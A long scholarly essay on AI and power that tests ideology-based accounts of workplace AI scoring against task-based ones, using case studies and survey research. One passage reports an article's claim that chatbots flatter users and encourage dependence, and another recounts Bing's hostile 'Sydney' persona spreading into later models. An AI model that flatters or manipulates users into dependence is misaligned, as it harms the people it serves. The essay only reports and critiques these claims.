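Software can score politeness only if people already think of politeness as something a phone call can have more or less of. Critics can therefore argue that a system of thought shaped the task before the software ran. The same argument applies to "compliance" and "risk".

Shevlane and Dafoe describe this step from the designer's side. In supervised learning, the designer gives a machine many labelled examples, and the machine learns to apply the same labels to new cases. This lets designers specify which behaviour they want to restrict, reward or punish. One example is judging whether somebody is taking part in a riot or just trying to visit nearby shops, which a machine can do only after someone has decided what a riot is.

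A defender can reply that defining and labelling are tasks too, since somebody has to mark hundreds of calls as polite or rude. The definition also doesn't have to be right. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that such assessments may be invalid, inaccurate or biased, but say they will often work well enough to serve the interests of whoever designed the scheme. An employer who wants cheerful voices can probably get them with a crude definition of cheerfulness.

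But the people who do this work may use categories they never chose. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe a tool Amazon built to screen job applications. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", because it had learned from past hiring in a male-dominated industry. They also describe a widely used healthcare algorithm that treated past spending on patients as a measure of their need for care. Because less had been spent on Black patients, it underestimated their needs. In both cases, the engineers could have done every task on the list competently and still built other people's past decisions into the system.

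People discovered both problems because they could compare the results with another standard, such as how ill the patients were. Amazon then abandoned its tool. A mistake is harder to see when everyone shares a single standard, for example if workers dispute their scores but accept the scoring method.

Newer software strengthens the critic's case in one respect. When Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, a designer needed a lot of labelled data to teach a machine a concept, so somebody had to look at many examples. An employer can now ask a language model whether a worker was polite without defining the word. The standard for politeness then comes largely from the model's training, and perhaps neither the employer nor the software's seller has thought about it. Lazar says researchers still need to study how such models encode social structures, and how this might give some people power over others.

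A critic who raises this objection still has to show that the categories in a list of tasks help to keep an unjust order going. A speed camera depends on the category of speed and a butcher's scales depend on the category of weight, but few people would call either ideology in the critical sense.

The objection matters more when AI changes which categories people use. An employer that used to measure only the length of calls may now also score their warmth. This changes how the employer understands its staff, and the task-based view explains the change rather well, because the employer could not score warmth on every call until a machine could judge it.

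### What wider accounts gain and lose

Several other accounts of AI include belief and culture, which suggests that Shevlane and Dafoe could have done so too. A defender could reply that these accounts become less precise as they cover more. Shevlane and Dafoe don't argue this, but it's a fair challenge to put to each account.

Lazar's account loses the least. He describes three ways AI shapes what people believe and want: by leading them to sources of information, by determining which of their posts other users see, and by targeting them with messages. In his view, the people who design search engines and recommender systems have extraordinary power over how billions of people see the world, even if they don't mean to change anyone's behaviour.

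He also proposes measuring such power by how large and robust its effects on a person are, how much of her life they cover, and how many people are subject to the same power-holder. A researcher could try to estimate each of these. Someone who could shift each voter's opinion by a fraction of a per cent would have very little power over any one of them, but could decide an election in an evenly divided country.

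Lazar's concept of power is broader than Dahl's. He counts breaking someone's arm as an exercise of power even if the victim then does nothing differently. But he also requires an agent who exercises the power, so his account doesn't cover beliefs that nobody shaped. Those would need a theory of structures, which he doesn't provide.

Kulveit and colleagues try to cover culture as a whole by treating beliefs, practices and values as variants that compete to spread, much as organisms do in evolution. Some variants, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, spread because they benefit the people who adopt them. Others spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Until now, all of them have needed people to hold them and pass them on, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limited the harm they could do. Communities badly weakened by their own beliefs tended to lose out to rivals,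 and the beliefs disappeared with them. If AI systems can create, select and spread ideas, an ideology might no longer need people, and could harm them more than any earlier ideology did.

Kulveit and colleagues' early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues say the actual harm was small.

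The example shows that a pattern can spread from one model to another, but not that it can do so without people, who shared the conversations and wrote the articles. The old limit was also loose, since ideologies have driven people to murder, suicide and genocide, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. More importantly for critics of ideology, the limit applied mainly to beliefs that ruined the communities that held them, so a belief that keeps people healthy, hard-working and badly paid can last for centuries, with or without AI.

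An ideology that circulated among machines would also need some way to affect people. The machines would have to control things people need, or do much of the talking through which people learn about the world. Kulveit and colleagues expect something like this to happen as AI replaces people in making, choosing and passing on culture. Their argument is about which tasks machines take over, and it differs from Shevlane and Dafoe's mainly in that nobody has to intend the outcome. So an account that starts from tasks can include much of what critics call ideology, as long as it doesn't require a power-holder who acts deliberately.

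Kulveit and colleagues are less precise about what counts as a loss. They define a system as aligned with people to the degree that it satisfies what people want, but they add in a footnote that culture shapes those wants. A culture that taught everyone to want whatever it provided would be perfectly aligned by this definition. They reply that one can still ask how a culture affects people's welfare. That is reasonable, but it brings back Lukes's problem of saying what is good for people apart from what they want.

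Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues divide power into five kinds: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. They define narrative power as the shaping of how people interpret and use facts, citing Gramsci and Foucault among others. This puts something like ideology on the list, but the boundary between narrative and epistemic power is vague. They say in one place that epistemic power determines what serves as fact. In another, they describe it as control of raw data and information systems, and put the shaping of knowledge under narrative power. If a chatbot tells a worker that scores out of 100 are the normal way to measure a phone call, it is hard to say which kind of power is involved.

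They also argue that some AI systems have become actors in society, alongside people, states and businesses. By their test, something is an actor if others must organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. They exclude culture, which they call "a context, not a decision-maker". The account therefore leaves out the kind of case that divides Hayward and Lukes. It comes closer to such cases when it discusses how AI sets norms. For example, job applicants rewrite their CVs to get past screening software, and many such adjustments can add up to a norm that nobody announced.

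The widest account is *From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* (2026), an article in the journal *Thesis Eleven*. It draws on actor-network theory, an approach associated with the French sociologist Bruno Latour that treats things as well as people as actors. Critics say this approach neglects structural and ideological power. In response, the article takes the idea of power-seeking from arguments like Carlsmith's and applies it to non-human things in general. A thing seeks power, in this sense, if it tends to extend what it does in ways that would increase its control over others or its ability to act. The main example is chatbots, which flatter their users and encourage them to become dependent, while the conversations provide data for stronger models.

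That may well happen, but how technology companies make money would explain it at least as well. The article also applies the idea to missiles, tanks and draft laws, and almost any successful technology would seem to fit it. The article usefully draws attention to stories about AI's future, which can attract resources before anyone knows whether a product does any good. But its claim that the word "power" needs no ideological content here is an odd answer to critics who think the approach neglects ideology.

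Shevlane and Dafoe's narrower claims have the advantage of being easier to disprove. They say that AI has less room to improve at identifying people than at judging behaviour, and events could prove them wrong. It's much less clear what evidence could show that a chatbot does not seek power in the article's sense.

### The call centre described both ways

Much of what a visitor to the call centre would see fits both the list of tasks and the description that adds the workers' faith in their scores. The workers speak warmly to customers, check their scores in the morning and get few warnings, but the bonus alone could explain all of this.

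We can make some predictions from the tasks that we couldn't make from the workers' beliefs alone. When supervisors could listen to only a sample of calls, night-shift workers may have guessed that nobody was listening to theirs. If so, the software should improve manners most at night. The employer should also begin to score more kinds of behaviour as scoring gets cheaper.

Other predictions depend on what the workers believe. Suppose the software breaks down for two months, and the employer announces that no calls are being recorded and everyone will get the average bonus. If the workers care only about bonuses and warnings, their phone manner should slip fairly soon. Workers who judge themselves by their scores should keep it up for longer, and some may ask when they will get their scores back.

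The task-based view can explain that too, since workers might carry on out of habit or because they doubt that the recording has stopped. Some votes would be harder to explain. Suppose the employer lets workers vote on whether to share the same total bonus equally from then on. A low scorer who cares only about money should vote in favour, but one who believes in the scoring might vote against it because she thinks that people with higher scores deserve more than she does.

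A defender of the task-based view could call the workers' belief in the scoring a background power resource, like the employer's money. The view would then allow for either result of the vote, but to predict the result, the defender would have to find out what the workers think of the scoring.

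## Historical and case-study evidence on whether ideology explains obedience

If call-centre workers obey because of bonuses, warnings and the difficulty of organising, an account of power that ignores their beliefs will still predict most of what they do. To show that ideology explains obedience, researchers have to find people whose obedience these reasons can't explain. The best-known attempts are decades-old studies of American steel and coal towns.

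### Dirty air in Gary and East Chicago

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson asked why Gary, Indiana, took 13 years longer than neighbouring East Chicago to pass an ordinance controlling air pollution. Both cities made steel, had similar populations and suffered from very dirty air, but East Chicago passed its ordinance in 1949 and Gary did not pass one until 1962.

His main answer was U.S. Steel, which had built Gary, a city that did not exist before 1906. The company dominated the local economy, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. Gary also had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked when it passed its ordinance. Crenson argued that U.S. Steel kept the issue off the agenda for years without campaigning against it, because people in Gary guessed how the company would react. When campaigners did approach its executives, the executives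 agreed that pollution was terrible and then did nothing. One activist wished there had been a fight, because it might have achieved something.

Crenson also used interviews with leaders in 51 American cities and found that air pollution was less likely to become a political issue where industry had a reputation for power.

Dahl's method of counting who wins open conflicts would have missed most of this, since nobody fought U.S. Steel. Polsby (1963), in *Community Power and Political Theory*, defended the demand for observable conflict, arguing that an infinite number of things fail to happen in any city and a researcher needs a reason to study one of them. He suggested looking for outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted and didn't get.

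East Chicago, a similar city next door, acted on the same problem, so Crenson had good reason to study Gary's silence. But the comparison is much weaker evidence of what people in Gary believed. In a town with one big employer, a resident who hated the smoke might have kept quiet because she feared for her job. Lukes, who gave the study great weight in 1974, argued that people would rather not be poisoned, other things being equal. He assumed that controlling pollution need not cause unemployment, but residents of Gary couldn't be sure of that. The pattern across the 51 cities has the same weakness, since cities with powerful industries may also have had more jobs to lose.

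Lukes placed the study on the borderline between his second and third dimensions, and the second seems enough to explain its findings. The Gary case is still a problem for Shevlane and Dafoe, who write that power can only be exercised by performing tasks, because U.S. Steel got what it wanted on air pollution for years while doing very little to get it. They could reply that they are concerned only with deliberate effects, or that the company's reputation was a background power resource, but either way their list of tasks would not explain what happened in Gary.

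### A mining valley in Appalachia

John Gaventa (1980), in *Power and Powerlessness*, looked more directly for evidence that power shapes beliefs. He studied the Clear Fork Valley, on the Kentucky-Tennessee border, where the American Association, a British-owned company, bought most of the land in the late nineteenth century. The valley was rich in coal, but most of its people were poor. Gaventa asked why such obvious inequality produced so little protest.

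He followed the valley over nearly a century because interviews at a single moment could not have shown whether people were content, frightened or resigned. He combined its history with interviews, election results and his own experience of working with local groups. He paid particular attention to times when the powerful had less control, because people who complain as soon as it is safe were probably never content.

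Gaventa concluded that Lukes's three dimensions of power had reinforced one another. Miners lost open conflicts, including strikes in the early 1930s, and local officials and union leaders kept some issues from being raised. Gaventa argued that after enough defeats, people stopped thinking they could challenge their situation. The valley's early developers had also presented industry as progress and mountain life as backward, which he thought helped weaken resistance.

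Fear could explain much of the same silence. Many residents depended on the company or the mine operators for their homes and jobs, and could lose both if they complained. Votes in the miners' national union are also poor evidence of what its members wanted. In 1969, miners in the area voted heavily to keep Tony Boyle as union president against a reformer, Joseph Yablonski, which could look like loyalty to a leader who served them badly. But a federal court later threw out the election because of violations of the law, and Boyle was eventually convicted of having Yablonski murdered.

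Protest did grow in the 1970s, when residents organised over strip mining and how little tax the landowners paid. If fear had been the only obstacle, people should have come forward with ready-made demands once the danger fell. Gaventa describes a slower process in which people first had to work out what their grievances were and come to believe they could do something about them. This is the best evidence in his book that beliefs mattered. But the most important belief seems to have been that protest would fail, which was reasonable after so many defeats.

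### Who believes the dominant ideology?

In *The Dominant Ideology Thesis*, Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner (1980) examined several centuries of British history and found little sign that ruling ideas ever persuaded the people at the bottom. Medieval peasants had beliefs of their own, and the church had limited means of teaching them anything else. Religion and ideas about family honour did more for the landowners, helping to keep their estates intact by regulating marriage and inheritance.

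The Victorian middle class believed in individual effort and free markets, but much of the working class did not. By the late twentieth century, schools and television could reach nearly everyone, but the ruling ideas had become less coherent. Survey researchers found that workers agreed with some of these ideas and disagreed with others, often inconsistently. Abercrombie, Hill and Turner concluded that the dominant ideology mainly unites the dominant class. They explained workers' obedience largely by what Marx called the "dull compulsion" of economic relations, roughly, the need to earn a living.

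Their argument challenges the view that owning the printing presses is enough to control what people think. But the historical evidence is too thin to fully support their conclusion, since few medieval peasants left any record of what they thought. Inconsistent beliefs also don't show that an ideology has failed. Gramsci expected common sense to be inconsistent, and a worker who half believes that low earners deserve their pay may be less likely to join a union than one who doesn't believe it at all.

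The argument also suggests looking at the call centre's managers, who may believe more firmly than the workers that a score out of 100 measures quality. They bought the software, and they decide what to do with the scores.

### What people say when the powerful can't hear

The political scientist James Scott lived for more than a year in a Malaysian rice-farming village, which he called Sedaka, and described it in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985). Combine harvesters had recently taken over work that poor villagers used to do by hand. In private, the poor called the rich stingy and complained that the machines had taken their wages. They rarely confronted the landowners, so a visitor might have thought they accepted their losses. Some stole rice or worked slowly. Groups of women tried to avoid planting rice for farmers who had hired the machines, without announcing a boycott.

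In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott collected similar cases from slavery, serfdom and caste. He used the term "public transcript" for what subordinates say and do in front of the powerful, and "hidden transcript" for what they say and do away from them. One of his examples comes from Mary Livermore, a white governess in the American South before the Civil War. An enslaved cook named Aggy, who was normally quiet and deferential, had watched her master beat her daughter. After he left the room, Aggy passionately told Livermore that a day of vengeance on white people was coming, a view her master would have had no idea she held.

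Scott distinguished two versions of false consciousness. In the thick version, subordinates actively believe in the values that justify their position. In the thin version, they merely think the order is natural or inevitable and resign themselves to it. He thought the thick version was nearly always wrong. He found the thin one more plausible but still mistaken, because people with no experience of any other order have often imagined one in which servants are masters or there are no masters at all. They may also accept that they can't change something for now, even if they don't think it is fair.

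Scott allowed that people might sincerely accept their subordination in two kinds of situation. In the first, many of them can expect to hold power later, as when the young obey the old knowing they will be old themselves. In the second, the powerful isolate subordinates from each other and watch them almost constantly, as in some prisons. A call centre could have a little of both, since workers may hope to become team leaders and software monitors every call. But it doesn't usually monitor the canteen or messages on workers' own phones, where they can have what Scott called a hidden transcript, the things subordinates say when the powerful can't hear them.

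Scott's cases show that outward deference is poor evidence of belief, which is a serious problem for anyone who infers from people's silence that they accept an ideology. But we can't estimate from these cases how many people privately accept their position, because angry remarks are more likely to end up in a book than sincere agreement. The villagers' complaints also relied on values they shared with the rich. A villager who calls a landowner stingy is saying that rich people should be generous, and can say so without questioning whether there should be landowners.

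### A strike that nobody joins

In 1832 the English radical William Benbow argued that working people could free themselves by a general strike. He thought they had not done so because of their "want of knowledge of their own worth and power". In *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, Roberts quotes Benbow as an early source of the idea that only a false belief keeps the oppressed from freedom.

Roberts finds an older version in Estienne de La Boétie's sixteenth-century *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*. La Boétie asked why so many people put up with one tyrant who had no power except what they gave him. Part of his answer was that some of them profit from guarding the rest. But Roberts points out that La Boétie moves too easily between the people as a whole and each person. A population may keep a tyrant in power even though no individual in it chooses to be ruled and none could end his rule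 alone.

Michael Rosen (1996), in *On Voluntary Servitude*, builds a more general objection on this difference. A belief may help rulers stay in power, but that doesn't explain why anyone holds it. Theorists of ideology often assume that a society somehow produces the beliefs it needs to survive, and Rosen asks them to explain how. In the meantime, he suggests more simply that the many obey the few because it is hard for the many to coordinate.

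Joseph Heath (2000) makes a similar case in *Ideology, Irrationality and Collectively Self-defeating Behavior*. Members of a group can understand their situation perfectly well and still keep doing something that harms them, if each of them does better by leaving the effort to the others. Critics tend to conclude that such people are deluded, but Heath thinks they should check for these incentives before calling anyone irrational.

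A game with invented numbers makes the point clearer. A call centre has 100 workers. All of them think that the scoring is unjust, and each knows that the others agree. Going on strike costs a worker £300 in lost pay. The employer offers more as the strike grows, so each striker adds £10 to what every one of the 100 workers receives, including those who stayed at work. One worker is deciding what to do:

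| Other workers on strike | Her gain if she works | Her gain if she strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0 | −£290 |
| 50 | £500 | £210 |
| 99 | £990 | £700 |

Striking leaves a worker £290 worse off, whatever the others do. Her strike is worth £1,000 to the workforce, but she receives only £10 of that and pays £300. Every worker faces the same choice, so if they care only about their own pay, nobody strikes and they all get nothing. If they all went on strike, each would gain £700.

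Benbow's remedy would not work here because the workers already understand the injustice that a leaflet would explain. They need a change in the payoffs, such as a union that gives each striker £300 out of past dues. Striking would then leave each of them £10 better off. The employer can also change the payoffs. If it used AI to identify likely strike organisers, and made that known, workers would expect to lose more by joining, even if none of them changed their mind about the scoring. The task-based view describes this kind of power well.

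Beliefs become more important if the rules change slightly. Suppose the employer gives all 100 workers £1,000 each if at least 60 go on strike, and nothing otherwise. A worker now gains by striking only if she expects exactly 59 others to join. If she wrongly thinks most of her colleagues are happy with the scoring, she will stay at work, and so will everyone who makes the same mistake, even though none of them has a false belief about justice.

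The economist Timur Kuran described people in Eastern Europe who remained submissive and even outwardly supportive of their governments for decades, until the apparent strength of the regimes collapsed in 1989. Many of them may have privately rejected communism all along. That would help explain the speed of the collapse, because each person who protested showed others that they were not alone.

Heath's argument has a limit, because people in much the same position as these workers sometimes strike even when strike pay doesn't cover their losses. They may feel loyal to their colleagues or ashamed to cross a picket line. An outlook such as socialism can encourage those feelings, so ideology in the descriptive sense may help explain why people resist, even where it isn't needed to explain why they obey.

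Collective action problems also can't explain what people say in private when they lose nothing by speaking. If the workers said in an anonymous survey that the scoring was fair, the £300 wouldn't explain their answer.

### Do disadvantaged people defend the system?

Psychologists have put such questions to hundreds of thousands of people. Much of this research tests system justification theory, which John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994. In *A quarter century of system justification theory*, Jost (2019) says people are motivated to defend existing social, economic and political arrangements, sometimes against their own interests. He drew partly on Marx and Gramsci and wanted to study false consciousness as a psychological process.

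Jost counts at least 38 experiments, published between 2005 and 2017, in which criticism of a system or a threat to it made people defend it more. In one, Americans read either that their society was deteriorating or that it was working well. Those who read the bad news rated powerful people as more intelligent and independent, though less happy. People also seem to accept what they can't avoid. Kristin Laurin found that both Democrats and Republicans viewed Donald Trump's election more favorably a week after his inauguration than a week before.

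In the most surprising version of the theory, Jost and three colleagues suggested in 2003 that the people who suffer most under a system might have the greatest need to justify it. It is uncomfortable to think that a system treats you badly and that you help to keep it going by putting up with it. People can relieve this discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, by deciding that the system is fair. Some American survey data seemed to fit, since poorer respondents were in some cases more likely to trust the government or to think that economic inequality was legitimate and necessary.

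Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, tested this idea on a much larger scale, using two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey, with 151,794 respondents in total. The average effect was usually either practically zero or the opposite of the prediction, with people of higher status seeing the system as more legitimate. He also did not find good evidence that the effect appears in more unequal countries or in those with more civil liberties, where dissonance should be greater. FORRT's *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*, an entry in a database of replications, lists Brandt's test as a failed replication of the 2003 study.

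Later cross-national studies mostly agree with Brandt. *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* (Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues, 2020) covers 66 samples from 30 countries, with 12,788 participants, and its co-authors include researchers from both sides of the debate. Participants placed themselves on a ladder from 1 to 10 according to their money, education and job, then answered questions about whether society was fair and whether they trusted its institutions. People on the top rung rated the system as more legitimate than people on the bottom rung did, by about 15 per cent of the scale (b = 0.152, 95% CI 0.142 to 0.162). The researchers tested eight factors that might reverse this relationship, such as inequality and self-esteem, and none did.

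Most of these samples were university students, who are not well suited to a study of oppression. Valdes, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-cultural test of competing hypotheses about system justification*, analysed data from 24,009 people in 42 countries and also measured objective status, using indicators like education and income. Again, higher status went with more support for the system. People on both the left and the right also defended the system more when the party they favoured was in power, which looks more like self-interest than a general need to justify whatever exists.

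Some studies have found the opposite pattern, nearly always with objective measures of status. Some of these studies come from countries with few civil liberties, where the dissonance theory would not predict this pattern. Valdes and colleagues suggest that poor people in countries such as China, India and Vietnam may support a system because it has recently reduced extreme poverty. If so, their support could be a fair judgement of what the system has done for them.

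Jost replies that Brandt tested a claim that isn't part of the theory. The 2003 paper said that disadvantaged people were not always, or even ordinarily, the system's strongest supporters, because the motive to justify the system competes with their concern for themselves and their group. But a 2004 paper by Jost and two co-authors, which Valdes and colleagues quote in shortened form, describes the most disadvantaged people as the most likely to defend existing arrangements.

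His second reply is better. If people simply believed what suited them, the rich would support the system far more than the poor, but Brandt found little consistent evidence of that either. In a survey of 1,500 Americans shortly before the 2016 election, income correlated only weakly with three measures of system justification (0.17 to 0.21), accounting for at most about 4 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The correlations for education were even lower. Jost thinks the real puzzle is why working-class people defend the system nearly as much as anyone else.

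Hope of getting rich doesn't seem to explain why poor people support the system nearly as much as anyone else. In a small national sample of low-income Americans, only 24 per cent thought that they might become rich one day, and those who did were no more supportive of the system than the rest. But overall support may not be very strong. On the main scale in the 30-country study, which ran from −3 to +3, the average answer was −0.64, so the typical participant leaned towards thinking that society was unfair.

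Support for an ideal can also easily be mistaken for support for the way things are. *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013) found that Americans of all statuses endorsed the system's ideals more to promote an ideal system than to defend the actual one, and that low-status people were more likely to notice where the two differed. A call-centre worker who agrees that good work deserves good pay may mean it as a complaint about her score.

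Jost's other evidence comes from tests that don't ask for opinions, such as the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people can pair a group with pleasant or unpleasant words. *Moderators of intergroup evaluation in disadvantaged groups* used data from 715,721 online participants in 14 countries and found that members of disadvantaged groups tended to favour other groups over their own on this test. This fits the theory, but people might also make such pairings quickly because they have heard them all their lives, whether or not they believe them.

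Another claim of the theory is that justifying the system makes people feel better, which would give poor people a reason to do it. The meta-analysis *Supporting the status quo is weakly associated with subjective well-being* (2024) combined 1,627 studies with more than 1.8 million participants. The correlation was 0.07, so support for the status quo accounts for about half of one per cent of the differences in well-being. Even if people justify the system to feel better, most seem to gain little comfort from it.

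None of these correlations measures obedience. Jost cites studies from New Zealand and the United States in which people who justified the system more were less inclined to support protest movements such as Black Lives Matter. These studies are closer to the question, but they can't show whether the belief came before the reluctance to support protest. *Social position and economic system justification in Canada* proposes that people reject beliefs that justify the system only when they are secure enough to do so. If so, fear of punishment could produce both the belief and the obedience. The proposal comes from an exploratory study and still needs testing.

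### How much of the explanatory claim survives

The claim that people generally obey because they have false beliefs about justice is poorly supported. Crenson's and Gaventa's cases have other good explanations, Scott found anger behind apparent consent, and disadvantaged people usually support the system no more than others do. In most of the recent reports from real call centres, workers dislike AI scoring but do as it requires anyway. An account of such cases based on monitoring, pay and the difficulty of organising probably loses little by leaving out ideology.

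The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that certain beliefs help to explain when obedience ends. Gaventa's miners needed to believe that a challenge might work, and the workers in the second strike game needed to know what their colleagues thought. A list of tasks would leave these beliefs out. An employer might have the same software and the same bonus in March and April, yet face a strike in April because somebody circulated a survey showing that nearly everyone hated the scoring. Calling all of these beliefs ideology would be a stretch, though, since some are just estimates of the chance of winning.

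If Abercrombie, Hill and Turner are right, ideology may also explain more about the people who introduce AI than about those who have to work under it. Heath's game takes the employer's choices as given, so it doesn't explain why managers wanted scores, or why they might keep using them if the scores didn't predict customer satisfaction.

Haslanger's and Foucault's theories are harder to test with this evidence, because neither needs the workers to be mistaken. Haslanger accepts that people may go along with an unjust practice because they can't coordinate on a better one, so the strike game could be part of her account. She would add that the game doesn't explain how a number came to count as the quality of a phone call. Even Roberts, who calls the usual theory of false consciousness "worthless", wants to keep the tradition from Gramsci through Althusser, which treats ideology as the norms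 and practices that guide what people do.

Brandt's surveys can't count for or against Haslanger's and Foucault's accounts, which need evidence of their own. A researcher could look for it by listening to what workers say in the canteen. If people who hate the scoring still rank each other by it when no manager is around, they have taken on its categories without approving of it. If they mention the scores only to laugh at them, Foucault's account fits that workplace less well.

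Rossi (2025), in *What Can Epistemic Normativity Tell Us About Politics?*, gives a reason to study ideology even if it does nothing to keep people obedient. In his example, people in a patriarchal society believe that "father knows best" because their fathers taught them so. By tracing where such a belief comes from, a researcher can find out who has the power to shape what others think, whether or not the belief holds the society together. In a call centre, the researcher might discover that "quality" means whatever a software company's sales team once decided. That would tell her something about who has power there, even if every worker obeyed only for the bonus.

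## Studies of how companies and executives talk about AI

A software company's sales material is worth studying if its sales team can decide what "quality" means in a call centre. Several critics have examined how AI companies and their executives talk, and some conclude that talk of tasks and capabilities is itself ideological. If they are right, Shevlane and Dafoe left ideology out of their account of power while writing it in ideological terms.

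### Technology as ideology

The idea is older than AI marketing. The German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse argued in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) that modern society gradually replaces dependence on a person with dependence on the "objective order of things", such as economic laws. For example, a worker who is told that the market requires shorter phone calls has nobody in particular to blame, whereas a serf knew which lord he worked for.

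Marcuse believed the technology worked. In the introduction to *One-Dimensional Man*, he wrote that society's capabilities were "immeasurably greater than ever before", but he complained that this society was irrational as a whole. Feenberg, in *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, finds two different arguments in Marcuse. The first, which comes from Marx, is that capitalism has adapted technology to its own needs, so technical progress could benefit everyone once people free it from those needs. The second is that technical reason is inherently suited to domination, under any economic system. Someone who accepts the first argument might keep the call centre's scoring software and let the workers own it, while someone who accepts the second would probably object to the scores whoever owned the software.

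Jürgen Habermas replied to Marcuse in the essay "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" (1968). He doubted that a freer society would produce a different kind of science, and he thought technical reasoning was appropriate in some areas of life. He objected to treating questions about how to live together as technical problems for experts, because people should settle those questions by discussion. In a lecture the same year, he discussed science and technology as a "glassy background ideology", presumably called glassy because people look through it.

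As in Haslanger's account, an ideology of this kind need not contain anything false. For example, managers who discuss only how well the software checks each call may never ask whether it should check them.

### Lists of capabilities on company websites

Zhang, Blodgett and Markl (2026) make a similar argument about AI marketing in *A natural language interface for everyday life*. They studied the websites of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, starting with the home pages for the companies' models and following links to collect as many technical reports, news releases, blog posts and pages about particular uses as they could find. The paper concentrates on models released in 2024 and 2025. Each researcher read separate parts of the material and wrote memos, and they worked out a shared interpretation in weekly meetings. They looked at videos and page design as well as words.

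Much of what Zhang and colleagues found consists of long lists of unlike things. OpenAI offered both "poetry" and "understanding cancer risk" as uses for GPT-5. An animated page of sample requests for ChatGPT included finding a yoga mat that won't slip and explaining nostalgia to a kindergartener. Meta reported tests of six "capabilities" of its Llama 3 model: English, reasoning, coding, Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. People judge a yoga mat and a conversation with a small child by different standards, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the lists make such things look interchangeable, as further items that the product can supply.

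They trace this habit to the way employers and educators talk about skills, drawing on the anthropologist Bonnie Urciuoli. People now use the word "skill" for listening, Photoshop and French. Each becomes something a worker owns, lists on her CV and takes from job to job. "Communication" then means something a manager can assess in a performance review, detached from any particular relationship. Where jobs are short and insecure, this way of talking also makes workers responsible for their own survival, since it implies that anyone who can't find work should have acquired better skills.

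On this account, AI companies have kept the list but now offer to rent people what they used to have to learn. They make this offer partly through sample requests. Google illustrates the promise that users can "learn anything" with a video in which someone uploads a scientific paper and asks for attractive 3D visuals that explain it, but doesn't say what learning would involve. The companies also publish scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. OpenAI announced GPT-4's results on the bar exam and sommelier exams. Meta and Google put scores from unrelated tests into a single table and add the price of using each model, so customers can compare reasoning and cost as they would when buying a household appliance.

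Zhang and colleagues say that this talk helps employers justify moving skills from workers to machines, which lowers wages and gives employers a pretext for layoffs. They say it also gives powerful people in different fields a common language, and they quote the provost's office of a major American university, which announced AI tools "designed to be an expert in almost any topic you desire". They add that it leads people to argue about whether AI can do a piece of work instead of about pay, conditions or what the work is for. They claim that all of this holds whether the companies' statements are "true, false, or hyped up".

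They expect little from researchers who correct exaggerated claims. A researcher who measures more accurately how well software judges empathy still treats empathy as something to measure. They would rather see workers organise and investigate their own conditions.

Zhang and colleagues' reading of the lists is persuasive, and anyone can check it, because the paper links to the 31 pages and videos it quotes. It's harder to say how typical those pages are, since the paper doesn't report how many Zhang and colleagues collected or how many had no such lists. The lists also have a simpler explanation, which the paper partly gives. A chatbot will accept almost any request, so its maker has to suggest some uses. Listing very different uses together doesn't necessarily persuade anyone that they are the same kind of thing.

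Comparing these lists with advertisements for early smartphones would help. If the same lists appeared there, Zhang and colleagues could say this confirms the long history they describe. But it would also suggest that the lists are better evidence about advertising than about AI.

The paper's evidence that this language has effects is much weaker. In the university announcement, administrators use language like the companies', but they might have bought the tools because of that language, because the tools were cheap, or because students were already using something similar. For wages and layoffs, Zhang and colleagues rely on other writers and on theory.

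### Fourteen texts by seven executives and investors

Zhang and colleagues work in critical discourse analysis, which studies how language reflects and supports relations of power. Critics of the field have long complained that its analysts find what their politics leads them to expect, lack a rigorous method, and don't test their claims. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) tries to address these complaints with fixed rules and some arithmetic.

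He drew up a list of 19 people with great influence over how companies fund, develop and use AI. Most were chief executives, and the rest were chief technology officers and venture capitalists. In March 2025 he searched for book chapters, opinion pieces and blog posts of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017, and found 32. He then selected 14 texts, two by each of the seven people who had written most on the subject. They were Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published nothing that qualified, though both often talk about AI elsewhere.

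Pérez-Urbina was looking for what he calls the techno-supremacy doctrine, an excessive trust in technology's superiority at solving social problems. He labelled individual sentences that supported or opposed it. One label, for instance, marks sentences that present technology as the main driver of progress. He counted the labels per 1,000 words and gave some of them double weight. If *P* is the total for the doctrine and *A* the total against it, then

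adherence = *P* − *A*

balance = (the smaller of *P* and *A*) ÷ (*P* + *A*)

In his worked example, a text has a *P* of 10 and an *A* of 5. Its adherence is 5, so it leans towards the doctrine. Its balance is 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33, on a scale from 0 (completely one-sided) to 0.5 (evenly divided).

The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the seven authors differed widely. Both of Andreessen's texts were one-sided and strongly in favour of it, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy scored heavily against it. Ten of the 14 texts both promised a near-utopian future and claimed that technology drives progress. Every text except Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* acknowledged risks, and in each case the author went on to manage, justify or resolve the concern in a way that favoured technology.

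Five of the seven authors also scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. Pichai, for example, wrote a fairly balanced article in 2020 about why Google thought governments should regulate AI, and a strongly favourable one in 2025 about a golden age of innovation. Pérez-Urbina suggests that technical breakthroughs, commercial competition and rivalry with China may explain the change. He also warns that two texts written for different audiences don't show that someone has changed his mind.

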